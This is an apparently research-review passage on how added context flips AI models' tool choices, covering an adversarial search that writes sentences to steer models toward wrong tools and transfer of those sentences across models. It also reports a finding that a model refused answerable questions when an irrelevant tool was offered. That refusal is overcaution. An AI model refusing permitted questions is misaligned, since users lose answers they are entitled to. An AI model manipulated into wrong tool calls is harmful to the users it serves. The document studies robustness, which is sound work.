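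Xu and colleagues therefore had three people judge 250 successful additions, mixed with 100 that had passed the automatic checks but caused no flip. The annotators didn't know the target, the model's choice or which group an addition belonged to. They judged whether each addition fitted naturally, whether the original answer was still the only correct one, and whether the addition contained decisive evidence for a different answer. A majority accepted 229 of the 250 successful additions (91.6%) and 93 of the 100 unsuccessful ones. These similar rates suggest that the search didn't succeed mainly by finding additions that changed the correct answer.

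The annotators also agreed fairly well. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was between 0.72 and 0.79 for the three questions.

The sample covered all seven datasets and all four systems, and the researchers give no separate result for tool choice. If the 91.6% rate also held for tool choice, about 55 of Jev's 60 flips would remain, or 79% of its 70 correct choices. But if the sample was split evenly across the datasets, only about 36 of the judged additions came from tool choice, and most or all of the 21 rejected additions could be among them. The paper prints none of the tool-choice additions, so readers can't judge them.

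Tool choice poses a particular difficulty because the next step in a task is often a matter of judgement. Suppose the user adds, "I hope the prices haven't gone up since we looked." The user has still asked for a booking, and BFCL's solution still calls `book_hotel`, but a careful assistant might search again to check the price. If an annotator accepted the sentence as harmless, the experiment would count that defensible search as a targeted flip.

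Using Gemma as both writer and checker adds to this concern. If Gemma misclassifies a remark as leaving the next step unchanged, it may write the remark in one run and approve it in the other. The checker doesn't see the target, so it can't judge by the likely outcome, but both runs can still make the same mistake. The main safeguard is the human check, which covered only a sample.

A measured failure rate can depend heavily on who checks the edited text, as a similar study shows. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the text of decision tasks in ways meant to preserve its meaning, using Jev's responses to develop the edits. Two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then answered the edited items without seeing the correct answers. Before this check, the edits had made Jev fail on 69.7% of the items it had originally got right, across all tasks. The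 rate fell to 36.6% when the researchers counted only edits after which both other models still answered correctly. Some of the excluded edits may still have preserved the meaning, since a model can also miss a hard question for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Lan and colleagues found far fewer tool-choice failures than the JevOut search did. On 60 BFCL items, their edits changed 3.3% of Jev's correct choices. The same edits changed between 0% and 1.7% of the correct choices made by five other decision models. The outside check did not alter these figures. Lan and colleagues counted a switch to any wrong tool as a failure, so their low rate can't be due to a stricter definition.

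The gap might be explained by how difficult the items were and how they were edited. The 3.3% fits two changed choices out of 60, which would mean that Jev had initially got every item right, compared with only 70 of 100 in the JevOut test. Jev probably favoured its chosen tool by a wider margin on the easier items. Lan and colleagues altered characters, words and sentences in ways meant to preserve the request, whereas Gemma added new information that it had selected to make another tool seem plausible. If the difference in edits matters more, a model could withstand typing errors and rewording but still be vulnerable to a carefully chosen background detail. No published test seems to have applied both methods to the same tool choices.

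### Do the flips recur?

A hosted model may answer the same input differently at different times, so a search with many tries could mistake a chance answer for a success. To rule this out, Xu and colleagues selected 100 of Jev's 312 successful cases across all tasks before running any repeats. Of these 100, 19 were tool choices. They sent each original text and its chosen addition to Jev another ten times. The addition led to the target all ten times in 93 cases, and at least eight times in 97.

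They also ran the original text repeatedly, because Jev's first correct answer might have been luck. In 94 of the 100 cases, Jev gave the correct answer in at least eight of ten calls with the original text and chose the target in at least eight of ten with an addition. Chance therefore explains few of the flips.

For seven of the 100 additions, Jev 1.13.0 did not always give the same output for the same input, although *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes this version's responses as deterministic. These additions may have left the target and its competitor nearly tied, so that a tiny numerical difference between calls could decide the outcome. A tester who sees a single wrong choice should repeat the call before blaming the added sentence.

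### Additions that work on other models

Xu and colleagues next took the additions they had found with one system and gave them unchanged to the others. They used one addition for each item, including items on which the search had failed, for which they took the addition that had come closest. The receiving system had to have answered the original item correctly, and a flip counted only if it picked the same wrong tool as the system for which the search had written the addition. These are the results for tool choice:

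| Additions developed on | Flips in Jev | Flips in OpenSourceJev | Flips in Von | Flips in plain Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | – | 20 of 52 (38%) | 10 of 42 (24%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| OpenSourceJev | 22 of 52 (42%) | – | 10 of 46 (22%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Von | 16 of 42 (38%) | 15 of 46 (33%) | – | 0 of 14 (0%) |
| Plain Qwen | 4 of 13 (31%) | 12 of 19 (63%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | – |

Additions developed on OpenSourceJev flipped 42% of Jev's choices, although the search for them didn't use Jev. A neutral sentence flipped 1.4%. The additions therefore can't work only through quirks of one model. The highest rate, 63%, was between the plain Qwen scorer and OpenSourceJev, which have the same weights, but this figure is rough because it is based on 19 items.

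The 42% is close to the 40% that Gemma achieved against Jev with one aimed sentence and no feedback. This suggests that additions may transfer largely because their content makes a certain tool seem relevant to any reader, and that fine-tuning against a particular system adds less. But the comparison is loose because the items differ, the target is the source system's most likely wrong tool and not necessarily Jev's, and a transferred addition can contain up to four sentences.

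Because some additions transfer between models, developers can run the search on an open model on their own computers and then test only the finished additions on the hosted model they use. An attacker could do the same, without first sending the hosted service dozens of suspicious variations. But most transferred additions failed, so passing this test does not show that a hosted model would withstand a search run directly on it.

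### The models that the experiment left out

None of the four systems is a large general model that writes its own tool calls, and none reasons in writing before it chooses. A reasoning model might recognize that the remark about the sister is irrelevant to the booking, or its reasoning might lead it to choose a new search. The JevOut results can't show which is more likely.

Some evidence suggests that larger models are also affected. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, report that irrelevant context changes individual predictions of large language models in ways that overall accuracy doesn't show. Xu and colleagues also point to an earlier method, Adaptive Distraction, which searches for irrelevant but coherent additions that mislead general-purpose language models. But neither establishes how often a harmless sentence would change the next tool such a model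 calls.

The method could be extended to models that give no probabilities, because a tester could run a weaker version on any model by recording which tool it calls. Xu and colleagues compared the two versions on 140 of Jev's correct decisions, 20 from each dataset. Selecting earlier attempts by margin, as the method normally does, led to 89 flips, while selecting them only by whether they had produced the target led to 79. Gemma saw no numbers in either version. Hiding the probabilities would therefore make the search somewhat less effective without preventing it.

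Other researchers have drawn on the result but do not appear to have repeated the experiment. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) cites it as related work and examines what happens when developers rename the options. *Jev-ToM* (2026), which tests how decision models reason about what other people know and believe, attaches reasons prepared in advance instead of searching for harmful ones. The flip rates for tool choice therefore still come from one team's search, which used one model to write the additions and covered at most 76 choices per system.

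## Whether tool choice is more fragile than other decisions, and why

In Jev and OpenSourceJev, the search by Xu and colleagues flipped a larger share of tool choices than of any other kind of decision. The other six datasets cover exam knowledge (MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA), reasoning about stories (MuSR), social situations (ToMBench), legal arguments (LAR-ECHR) and questions with several correct answers (SATA-Bench). The researchers used 100 test items from each, with the same writer, checks and limit of 64 tries for all of them. This makes the comparison fairer than one between separate studies, but the tasks differ in many ways besides whether they involve tools.

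### Tool choices compared with the other six datasets

Adding up the published counts for the other six datasets gives the following comparison. The intervals are approximate.

| System | Tool choices flipped | Other decisions flipped | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 60 of 70 (85.7%) | 252 of 438 (57.5%) | +28 | 19 to 38 |
| OpenSourceJev | 67 of 76 (88.2%) | 171 of 252 (67.9%) | +20 | 11 to 30 |
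| Von | 46 of 57 (80.7%) | 194 of 271 (71.6%) | +9 | −2 to 21 |
| Plain Qwen scorer | 11 of 22 (50.0%) | 174 of 263 (66.2%) | −16 | −38 to 6 |

The gaps in Jev and OpenSourceJev are probably not due to chance. Von's gap is small enough to be due to chance. The plain Qwen scorer's gap is in the opposite direction, but that scorer had only 22 correct tool choices to begin with.

The other tasks also differed widely from one another, which the combined figures don't show. For Jev, the flip rate ranged from 40.0% on legal arguments to 76.4% on social situations. The rate for social situations is only 9 points below the rate for tool choice, and with about 70 items in each group, that difference could be due to chance. In Von, the search flipped all 16 initially correct SuperGPQA answers and 16 of 18 MMLU-Pro answers, so exam questions were at least as easy to flip as tool choices.

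Counting only flips in which the wrong option received a probability of at least 0.7 changes the result for Von. The search produced such a flip for 40.4% of Von's tool choices and 56.8% of its other decisions, which means that Von chose many of the wrong tools by only a narrow margin. For Jev, the figures are 72.9% of tool choices and 40.6% of other decisions. Tool choice therefore looks especially fragile in Jev and OpenSourceJev, but these results don't show that this is true of decision models in general.

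### Initial confidence does not explain Jev's gap

Jev was more sure about tools than about exam answers, so low confidence would not explain any extra fragility in its tool choices. It gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.9 in 51 of its 70 correct tool choices (73%), compared with 239 of 438 other decisions (55%).

| Jev's initial probability for the correct option | Tool choices flipped | Other decisions flipped |
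|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 41 of 51 (80%) | 91 of 239 (38%) |
| Below 0.9 | 19 of 19 (100%) | 161 of 199 (81%) |

Confident tool choices flipped about as often as unconfident decisions of other kinds. If the other decisions had included the same share of confident ones as the tool choices did, about 50% of them would have flipped instead of 57.5%. Allowing for confidence therefore widens Jev's gap from 28 points to about 36. The legal questions, where only 6 of 46 confident answers flipped, don't explain the gap either. Without them, the search flipped 44% of the other confident decisions, compared with 80% of confident tool choices.

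The upper row covers a wide range of initial margins. With two options, the target trails by 2.3 on the margin's logarithmic scale when the correct option has a probability of 0.91, and by 6.9 when that probability is 0.999. If Jev's confident tool choices were mostly near 0.91 and its confident exam answers near 0.999, a much smaller change in the margin would have been enough to reverse the tool choices. Comparing decisions with the same initial margin would settle whether this explains the difference.

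### The gap appears when the text is aimed at a wrong tool

In Jev and Von, a sentence aimed at the target flipped tool choices clearly more often than other decisions. A neutral sentence, written without knowledge of the target, did not flip tool choices clearly more often. The table shows the share of initially correct decisions that one sentence changed to the target.

| System | Neutral, tool choices | Neutral, other decisions | Aimed, tool choices | Aimed, other decisions |
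|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.4% | 2.3% | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| OpenSourceJev | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Von | 8.8% | 7.4% | 33.3% | 19.2% |
| Plain Qwen scorer | 0% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 19.0% |

Across the four systems, neutral sentences flipped 9 of 225 tool choices (4.0%) and 72 of 1,224 other decisions (5.9%). There are too few flips to rule out a modest difference in either direction, but there is no sign of the large gap found in the search. These results give no reason to think that tool choices change more easily than exam answers whenever the wording changes. Tool choices seem more vulnerable to text that makes a particular wrong tool look relevant.

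The gap also emerges at different stages in the two systems. Jev's tool choices flipped three times as often as its other decisions after a single aimed sentence. In OpenSourceJev, one aimed sentence produced a gap of only 3 points, and the 20-point gap appeared when the search could try up to 64 additions and build on the better ones. The gap may therefore have different causes in each system.

Jev's tool choices flipped more often than its other decisions even when the search had not adapted to Jev. In the transfer test, additions written against the other three systems flipped 39% of Jev's tool choices and 22% of its other decisions. The same items can appear up to three times in these figures, so they are less certain than the counts suggest.

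### Large general models

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for large models that write their own tool calls. It added irrelevant or misleading text to eleven tests, two of which involved using tools to serve the customers of a shop and an airline. When an unrelated chat history was added, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on the shop tasks fell from 74.8% to 40.0%, more than on any other test. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b also fell most on the shop tasks, but the other four models did not.

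The kind of text mattered too. An unrelated document lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by only 4.4 points on the shop tasks, compared with 12.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tests score whole tasks, so a lower score may come from wrong arguments or a misread result rather than a wrong tool. The models also date from 2025. These results are consistent with the idea that tool use can be unusually sensitive to context, but they don't show that choosing the tool is the part that fails.

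### Possible explanations

Xu and colleagues did not test why tool choices flipped more often, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

#### Close alternatives

Tools in one list often do similar things to the same objects. The multi-turn conversations in BFCL draw on eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. According to the analysis in *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), these services have 128 functions in total, and a conversation uses fewer than two services on average. A model therefore has to choose among operations that share much of their vocabulary, and a small shift in emphasis might lead it to choose a similar tool instead.

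Research on the inner workings of language models gives this hypothesis some support. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied open general models with up to 27 billion parameters, mostly on single requests. For two or three example requests per tool, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed by the end of the prompt, and averaged these states to get a vector for the tool. On BFCL items, the models tended to make more errors when a new request's hidden state was about equally close to two tool vectors. When a wrong call and a right call were paired at random, the wrong one was closer to such a tie in 61–78% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures are rough because each of the four models made only 13 to 61 errors.

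The researchers also moved the hidden state gradually from one tool's vector towards another's. The similarities changed smoothly, but the tool call switched at a single point. In the hotel example, the second remark similarly changed a choice that the first had only weakened.

But one of their results complicates the hypothesis. Tools with almost the same meaning, such as `send_email` and `send_message`, had nearly parallel vectors, and adding the difference between them never switched the call. Models may thus easily confuse very close tools even if it is hard to switch the choice deliberately. Close alternatives are also not unique to tool choice, since exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers.

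To test the hypothesis, a researcher could rate how similar the correct tool and the target are in each JevOut item and check whether the more similar pairs flipped sooner. The number of tries before the first flip would be more informative than the final result, because the search eventually flipped nearly all of Jev's tool choices. A stronger test would keep the conversation and the number of tools fixed and replace only the target with a tool less similar to the correct one.

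#### Tools that the task needs later

Unlike a wrong answer to an exam question, a wrong tool may become the right one two steps later. When a user asks the travel assistant to find a hotel, the correct tool is `search_hotels`, and `book_hotel` will probably follow. If the user adds, "Last year we lost our favourite place because we hesitated", this remark about booking might lead a model to call `book_hotel` too early, even though it can't book before searching. Tools that will be needed later are common in BFCL, where the official solutions to the standard multi-turn tasks average 5.7 calls per conversation.

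*ToolMenuBench* (2026) offers a hint from a different setting. It adds several kinds of unsuitable tools to a list and tests methods that shorten the list before a model chooses. With one method, tasks succeeded 84.4% of the time when the added tools were "premature", apparently meaning that they belonged to a later stage, and 88.4% to 90.6% of the time with the other kinds. But the models made slightly fewer wrong calls when the added tools were premature than with any other kind, so the lower success rate may have a different cause, such as the method removing a tool that the task needed.

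This hypothesis is easy to check with the official solutions. A researcher could divide the JevOut targets into tools that the solution calls later and tools that it never calls. If the hypothesis is right, the search should have flipped choices to the first group more often or in fewer tries, even after controlling for the tools' similarity and the target's initial probability.

#### Text inside the latest request

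For tool choices, the added sentences go into the user's last message, next to the instruction. In the story, legal and other passage-based tasks, they go between the sentences of the passage. A model that gives special weight to the latest message might treat sentences added there as part of the request.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that changing one word of a request can determine whether a model calls a tool at all. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open general model. In coding tasks, replacing a verb such as "write" with one such as "discuss" made the model answer in text instead of calling a tool, although hundreds of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions stayed the same. But the verb changes what the user wants, so the model was often right to respond differently, and the researchers kept only pairs of prompts in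 which the switch occurred. Their experiment doesn't show that a remark has the same effect when it leaves the request unchanged, or that a single word can change which tool a model picks.

In *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, two open models acted on a distractor 9 to 19 points more often when it appeared beside a cue useful for the task. Remarks in a user's last message always have useful text beside them. But the distractors in that study were things an agent could carry out, whereas the JevOut additions only give background.

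Results on JevOut's exam questions are some evidence against this hypothesis. In MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, the additions come directly before the question, yet the search flipped fewer of Jev's answers there (53%) than in the four datasets with passages (59%). A proper test would put the same sentence in the user's last message, in an earlier message and in a tool result, leaving everything else unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, the flip rate should be highest when the sentence is in the last message.

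#### Cues learned in training

Models may also have learned to react strongly to any mention of a tool's subject, because in most requests the subject is enough to identify the right tool. Wu and colleagues found that on ordinary items, a sentence encoder, a simpler model that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning, could identify the right tool from the request alone about as well as they could from the large model's hidden state. A model trained on such requests can do well by matching subjects to tools, but it would then make mistakes when a user mentions the subject of one tool while asking for another.

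The choice of training data does seem to affect this kind of error. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models fine-tuned on different collections of function calls. On 240 BFCL items for which no tool was suitable, the models wrongly called a tool 17, 11 and 6 times, and each time the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` in response to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas". These numbers are small, and the errors concern whether to call a tool, not which one to call.

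Training can't fully explain the JevOut results. OpenSourceJev and the plain Qwen scorer have the same weights and therefore the same training, but only OpenSourceJev flipped more often on tools than on other decisions. If the difference isn't due to the scorer's 22 items, the way a system presents and scores its options must also contribute.

Researchers could isolate the effect of training by fine-tuning two copies of an open model on the same requests. In one copy's training data, users would also often mention the subject of a tool they don't need. If learned cues cause the extra fragility of tool choice, that copy should lose much of it and change less on exam questions. Outsiders could not run this experiment on Jev because only TypeSafe can retrain it.

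#### Sentences that are easier to write

The gap may come as much from Gemma, the writer, as from the tested systems. A tool's description states what the tool is for, so Gemma can read it and mention something related. Gemma needs some knowledge of law or physics to make a wrong answer in those fields look plausible without making it correct. The results of training Gemma are consistent with this. Training hardly helped on tools, perhaps because Gemma had little left to learn there, but it raised single-attempt flips in Jev from 52 to 78 on the other six datasets.

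If ease of writing were the main cause, though, single aimed sentences should work clearly better on tools in every system, but in OpenSourceJev they worked hardly any better. If Gemma's limited knowledge protected the exam answers, repeating the experiment with a more knowledgeable writer should shrink the gap.

### Whether the official next tool is the only right one

All of these hypotheses assume that the flipped choices were errors. This is less certain for tool choices than for exam questions, because a checkpoint counts only the official next tool as correct, even when another tool would also work.

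*CAREFUL-Bench* classifies 532 of the 1,142 calls in the benchmark's official solutions to the standard multi-turn tasks as reads, which look something up without changing anything. This raises a concern that some targeted flips are harmless. When a task needs two pieces of information, the model can often look them up in either order and give the user the same result, but switching which one it looks up first would still count as a targeted flip.

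This problem is worse because Xu and colleagues always targeted the most probable wrong tool. If a second tool is just as suitable as the official one, a competent model will probably rank it second, and it will become the target. Exam questions are less prone to this because their writers intend only one answer to be correct.

Audits of similar benchmarks confirm that official answers can be too narrow or wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL V4, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). The causes included incorrect official answers and checks that accepted only one route to a goal. This rate covers whole tasks across all four benchmarks, so it doesn't show how many of the 100 JevOut checkpoints have more than one good next tool. *Switchcraft*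 (2026) examines labels for the next call, which are closer to the JevOut checkpoints. It reports mistakes in the labels of CONFETTI, the benchmark that scores individual turns, that had to be corrected before the benchmark could be used.

Two of Jev's results suggest that ties between equally good tools are not the main cause of its flips. Jev gave the official tool a probability of at least 0.9 in most of the choices that later flipped, and adding neutral sentences changed almost nothing. If such ties were the main cause, the probabilities should have been more even, and almost any added sentence might have changed the choice. But Jev may have learned a customary order of steps and give it a high probability even where another order would work.

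Neither result rules out the possibility that the added sentence itself makes the target a reasonable choice. A sentence aimed at a tool is more likely to do this than a neutral one. The contrast between aimed and neutral sentences could therefore arise because Jev is fragile or because some additions changed the right answer.

The human check was meant to exclude such additions, but its result is pooled across all tasks. The effect on Jev's 28-point gap depends on how many of the 21 rejected additions came from tool choices, which made up about 36 of the 250 sampled if the sample was split evenly:

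| Rejected additions that came from tool choices | Valid flips, tool choices | Valid flips, other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 21 (an even spread) | 79% | 53% |
| 13 of 21 | 55% | 55% |
| 21 of 21 (the worst case) | 36% | 58% |

The calculation reduces Jev's flip rates by the share of rejected additions in each group. The gap would disappear if the annotators had rejected 13 tool-choice additions, which would mean they accepted 64% of the additions for tools and 96% of the others. A difference that large seems unlikely, but the pooled figure can't rule it out. The calculation may also reduce the flip rates somewhat too much, because the search may have found a second, valid addition for an item whose sampled addition the annotators rejected.

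The researchers sampled every dataset, so they could settle part of the question by publishing the result for each. In a fuller check, annotators would list every acceptable next tool at each checkpoint, once before and once after the addition, without knowing what any model chose. Only a switch to a tool missing from the second list would count as an error. A simpler measure would count only switches from a lookup to a tool that makes a change the user has not yet agreed to, such as from `search_hotels` to `book_hotel`. This would miss many real errors, but the order of lookups could no longer inflate the count.

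## The effect of ordinary conversation history and irrelevant text

In the JevOut experiment, a program wrote and selected sentences to mislead a model. Most of the text around a real request comes from earlier questions, tool results and notes, and isn't meant to mislead. Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme form of harmless text, random letters. The letters barely changed the average accuracy of most models, but they made the models answer some questions correctly more often and others less often.

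### What a steady average hides

Eight general language models, with reasoning switched off or as low as the model allowed, answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The questions did not involve choosing tools. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times after a message containing about 10,000 tokens of made-up words. There were ten different messages, each used twice per question.

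The invented figures below show how gains and losses can cancel out.

| Question | Correct without the text | Correct with the text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| D | 30% | 80% | +50 |
| E | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Average | 56% | 56% | 0 |

To capture changes that cancel out, Zhang and colleagues also average the sizes of the changes while ignoring their direction, and call the result instability. Here it is 20 points, because two of the five questions changed by 50. They also report the average loss on the tenth of questions that suffered most. These are their results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the accuracy:

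| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
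| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The average accuracy of gpt-4.1 did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. The most stable model, gpt-5.5, changed by at most 0.9 points on average on each of the four benchmarks. Averages changed more in a few cases. The made-up words raised gemini-3.1-flash-lite's score on GPQA by 8.5 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on SimpleQA by 5.9 points.

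Some instability would appear even if the text had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 tries will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. The researchers estimated this noise from the answers given without the text and subtracted it, so the table shows only the remaining instability.

An instability of 5 points could come from small shifts on many questions or large shifts on a few, so it is not the share of answers that flipped. Here it came mostly from large shifts on a few questions. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. The measure may understate the effect of any single text because the researchers averaged over the ten texts before dropping the direction of the change. If one text helped with a question and another hurt, the two effects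 cancelled.

Different models failed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes in accuracy averaged 0.00, and their lists of worst-affected questions overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. A model's uncertainty about a question weakly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. Developers therefore have to test the model they use to find out which requests are at risk from meaningless filler. By contrast, some of the JevOut additions misled several models, probably because of their meaning, which random letters lack.

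### More natural text, longer text and more reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also gave gpt-5.4 text that resembles what an agent accumulates, including random web pages and a chat history in which the model had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. The chat history caused the most instability of any text they tried. They suggest that it disturbs the model more because its question-and-answer format resembles the task. If so, an agent's earlier tool calls might disturb its next tool choice in the same way, but they did not test this.

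Even ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect. As the text grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, gpt-5.4's loss on its worst tenth of questions kept rising, while gpt-5.5's levelled off after 100. The length of the text also affected which questions changed. For gpt-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens correlated fairly well with those at 100 (0.59) but hardly at all with those at 10,000 (0.08), so a test with short contexts would have missed many of the questions the model failed with long ones.

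Letting a model reason before answering reduced the problem. Prompting gpt-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. Gpt-5.4 improved sharply when its reasoning setting was raised from none to low, but going from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses any further.

The benefit of high reasoning effort may not carry over fully to tool choice. In gpt-5.4's most affected MMLU-Pro questions, 62% of the errors that appeared with the added text were calculation mistakes, which have no obvious counterpart in choosing a tool. High reasoning effort removed most of these mistakes but left cases where the model solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. An agent that misunderstands a request in this way could well call the wrong tool.

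A more capable model isn't necessarily more stable. Training that turned the open model gemma-4-12B into a chat assistant raised its accuracy on the older MMLU exam from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its loss on the worst tenth of the questions also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

### Long conversations, tool results and tool lists

A model can safely ignore all of a string of random letters, but in a long conversation it has to find the one detail that the next call requires and ignore most of the other text. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested this with models that write their own tool calls. They used general models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, and two small models specialised in function calling, ToolACE-8B and BitAgent-8B.

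In the conversation test, a detail appears early and a much later request depends on it. For example, a user mentions where the office is and eventually asks for the weather there. In one version the user states the detail, and in the other an earlier tool call returns it as structured data (JSON). The researchers built 100 conversations of each kind and extended them from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. A call counted as correct if it passed BFCL's syntax-tree check, which covers both the tool and its arguments.

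| Model | Stated by user, 10,000 tokens | Stated by user, 80,000 tokens | In a tool result, 10,000 tokens | In a tool result, 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 99% | 38% | 19% |
| BitAgent-8B | 49% | 28% | 87% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 10% | 23% | 2% |
| ToolACE-8B | 24% | 10% | 91% | 29% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 15% | 5% | 82% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 24% | 22% | 10% |

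Kate and colleagues report a loss of 13% to 40%, but individual models varied far more than that. Granite's accuracy fell by 78 points when the detail was in a tool result, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose by three when the user had stated it. Average accuracy across the six models fell by 10 points when the user had stated the detail and by 41 when it was in a tool result.

The form in which the detail appeared mattered at least as much as length, since Llama-3.1-70B handled 80,000 tokens almost perfectly in one version and failed four times out of five in the other. Many of the failures probably had little to do with choosing a tool. If a model correctly identifies a request for the weather but fails to retrieve the office's location, it will call the right tool with the wrong location.

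Another test measured how well models read long tool results, without asking them to call any tools. The researchers wrote 566 questions about hotel, flight and car-rental data, such as which cars come with free cancellation. As the results grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped only from 69% to 64%, while Llama-3.1-70B's dropped from 74% to 35% and Mistral Large's from 72% to 6%. In these cases, the answer was in the first record. With 80,000 tokens, every model did better when the answer was in the eighth record, closer to the question at the end. A model that misreads a result may then choose the wrong tool. For example, an agent that overlooks a suitable hotel might search again.

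The remaining test used BFCL requests and added unrelated tools to the tool list, which ranged from about 49 tools to about 741. On the `multiple` items, accuracy fell from a high of 94% to a low of 78% for GPT-4o, and from 95% to 20% for Llama-3.1-70B. Mistral Large fell from 94% to zero, partly because its responses became wordy and included invented function names. These scores, too, reflect errors in arguments and formatting.

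All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and accept about 128,000 tokens. Nobody appears to have published the same three tests for current models. Some newer models accept up to a million tokens, but a model that accepts more text doesn't necessarily use it well. Zhang and colleagues found small average changes in gpt-5.5, which is encouraging, but they tested it on exam questions and with texts no longer than the shortest conversations in *LongFuncEval*.

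### Offering a tool that the question does not need

A tool can affect a model's behaviour even if the model never calls it. For *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues wrote 500 simple questions in ten subject areas and paired each area with a tool that could not answer them. For example, the question of which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather came with a tool that looks up the current weather in a city. They tested six general-purpose models, mostly from 2025.

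Each model answered every question without the tool, then with the tool available, and then with the tool available after an earlier exchange in which the model had called it to answer a suitable question. This table gives the share of correct answers, and how often the model called the unnecessary tool:

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool offered | Correct, after an earlier call | Called the tool when offered | Called it after an earlier call |
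|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 39.0% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 26.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 65.2% | 76.0% | 53.0% |

In total, the models answered 2,945 of 3,000 questions correctly without the tool, but got 1,056 of those wrong once it was available. Llama often called the tool and then failed to give the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called it and instead refused to answer. For example, it named the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but with the weather tool available it replied that it could only give weather information. An irrelevance test like BFCL's would count this response as correct because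 the model made no call, even though the user got no answer.

Introducing the tool had made 1,056 previously correct answers incorrect. After the earlier tool call, 410 of these were correct again, while 232 answers that had stayed correct when the tool was introduced became incorrect. For Llama, 165 answers became correct again and 31 became incorrect, a difference too large to be chance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 64 became correct again and 81 became incorrect. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of these changes could be random. A model that refuses certain questions about half the time will appear to recover some answers and lose others even when the earlier call has no effect.

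The failures seem to come from models misinterpreting the tool's presence. When Paturi and colleagues added an instruction saying that tools are optional and don't limit which questions the model may answer, Llama's share of correct answers with the tool available rose from 38.0% to 83.6%, and Flash-Lite's from 23.4% to 64.4%. But the instruction also made GPT-OSS 20B, which had hardly been affected by the problem, less likely to call the tool when a question required it. Its call rate on those questions fell from 94.4% to 72.4%.

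The study measures whether answers are correct and offers only one tool at a time, so it doesn't show how often an irrelevant tool leads a model to choose the wrong tool from several. All six models called the unnecessary tool less often after an earlier successful call, which is some evidence that a single success does not make models repeat a tool out of habit.

### When a tool that used to work stops working

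A habit might need more than one success to form. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) studied 90-turn sessions in which the agent could learn from experience which tools worked. The design comes from a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

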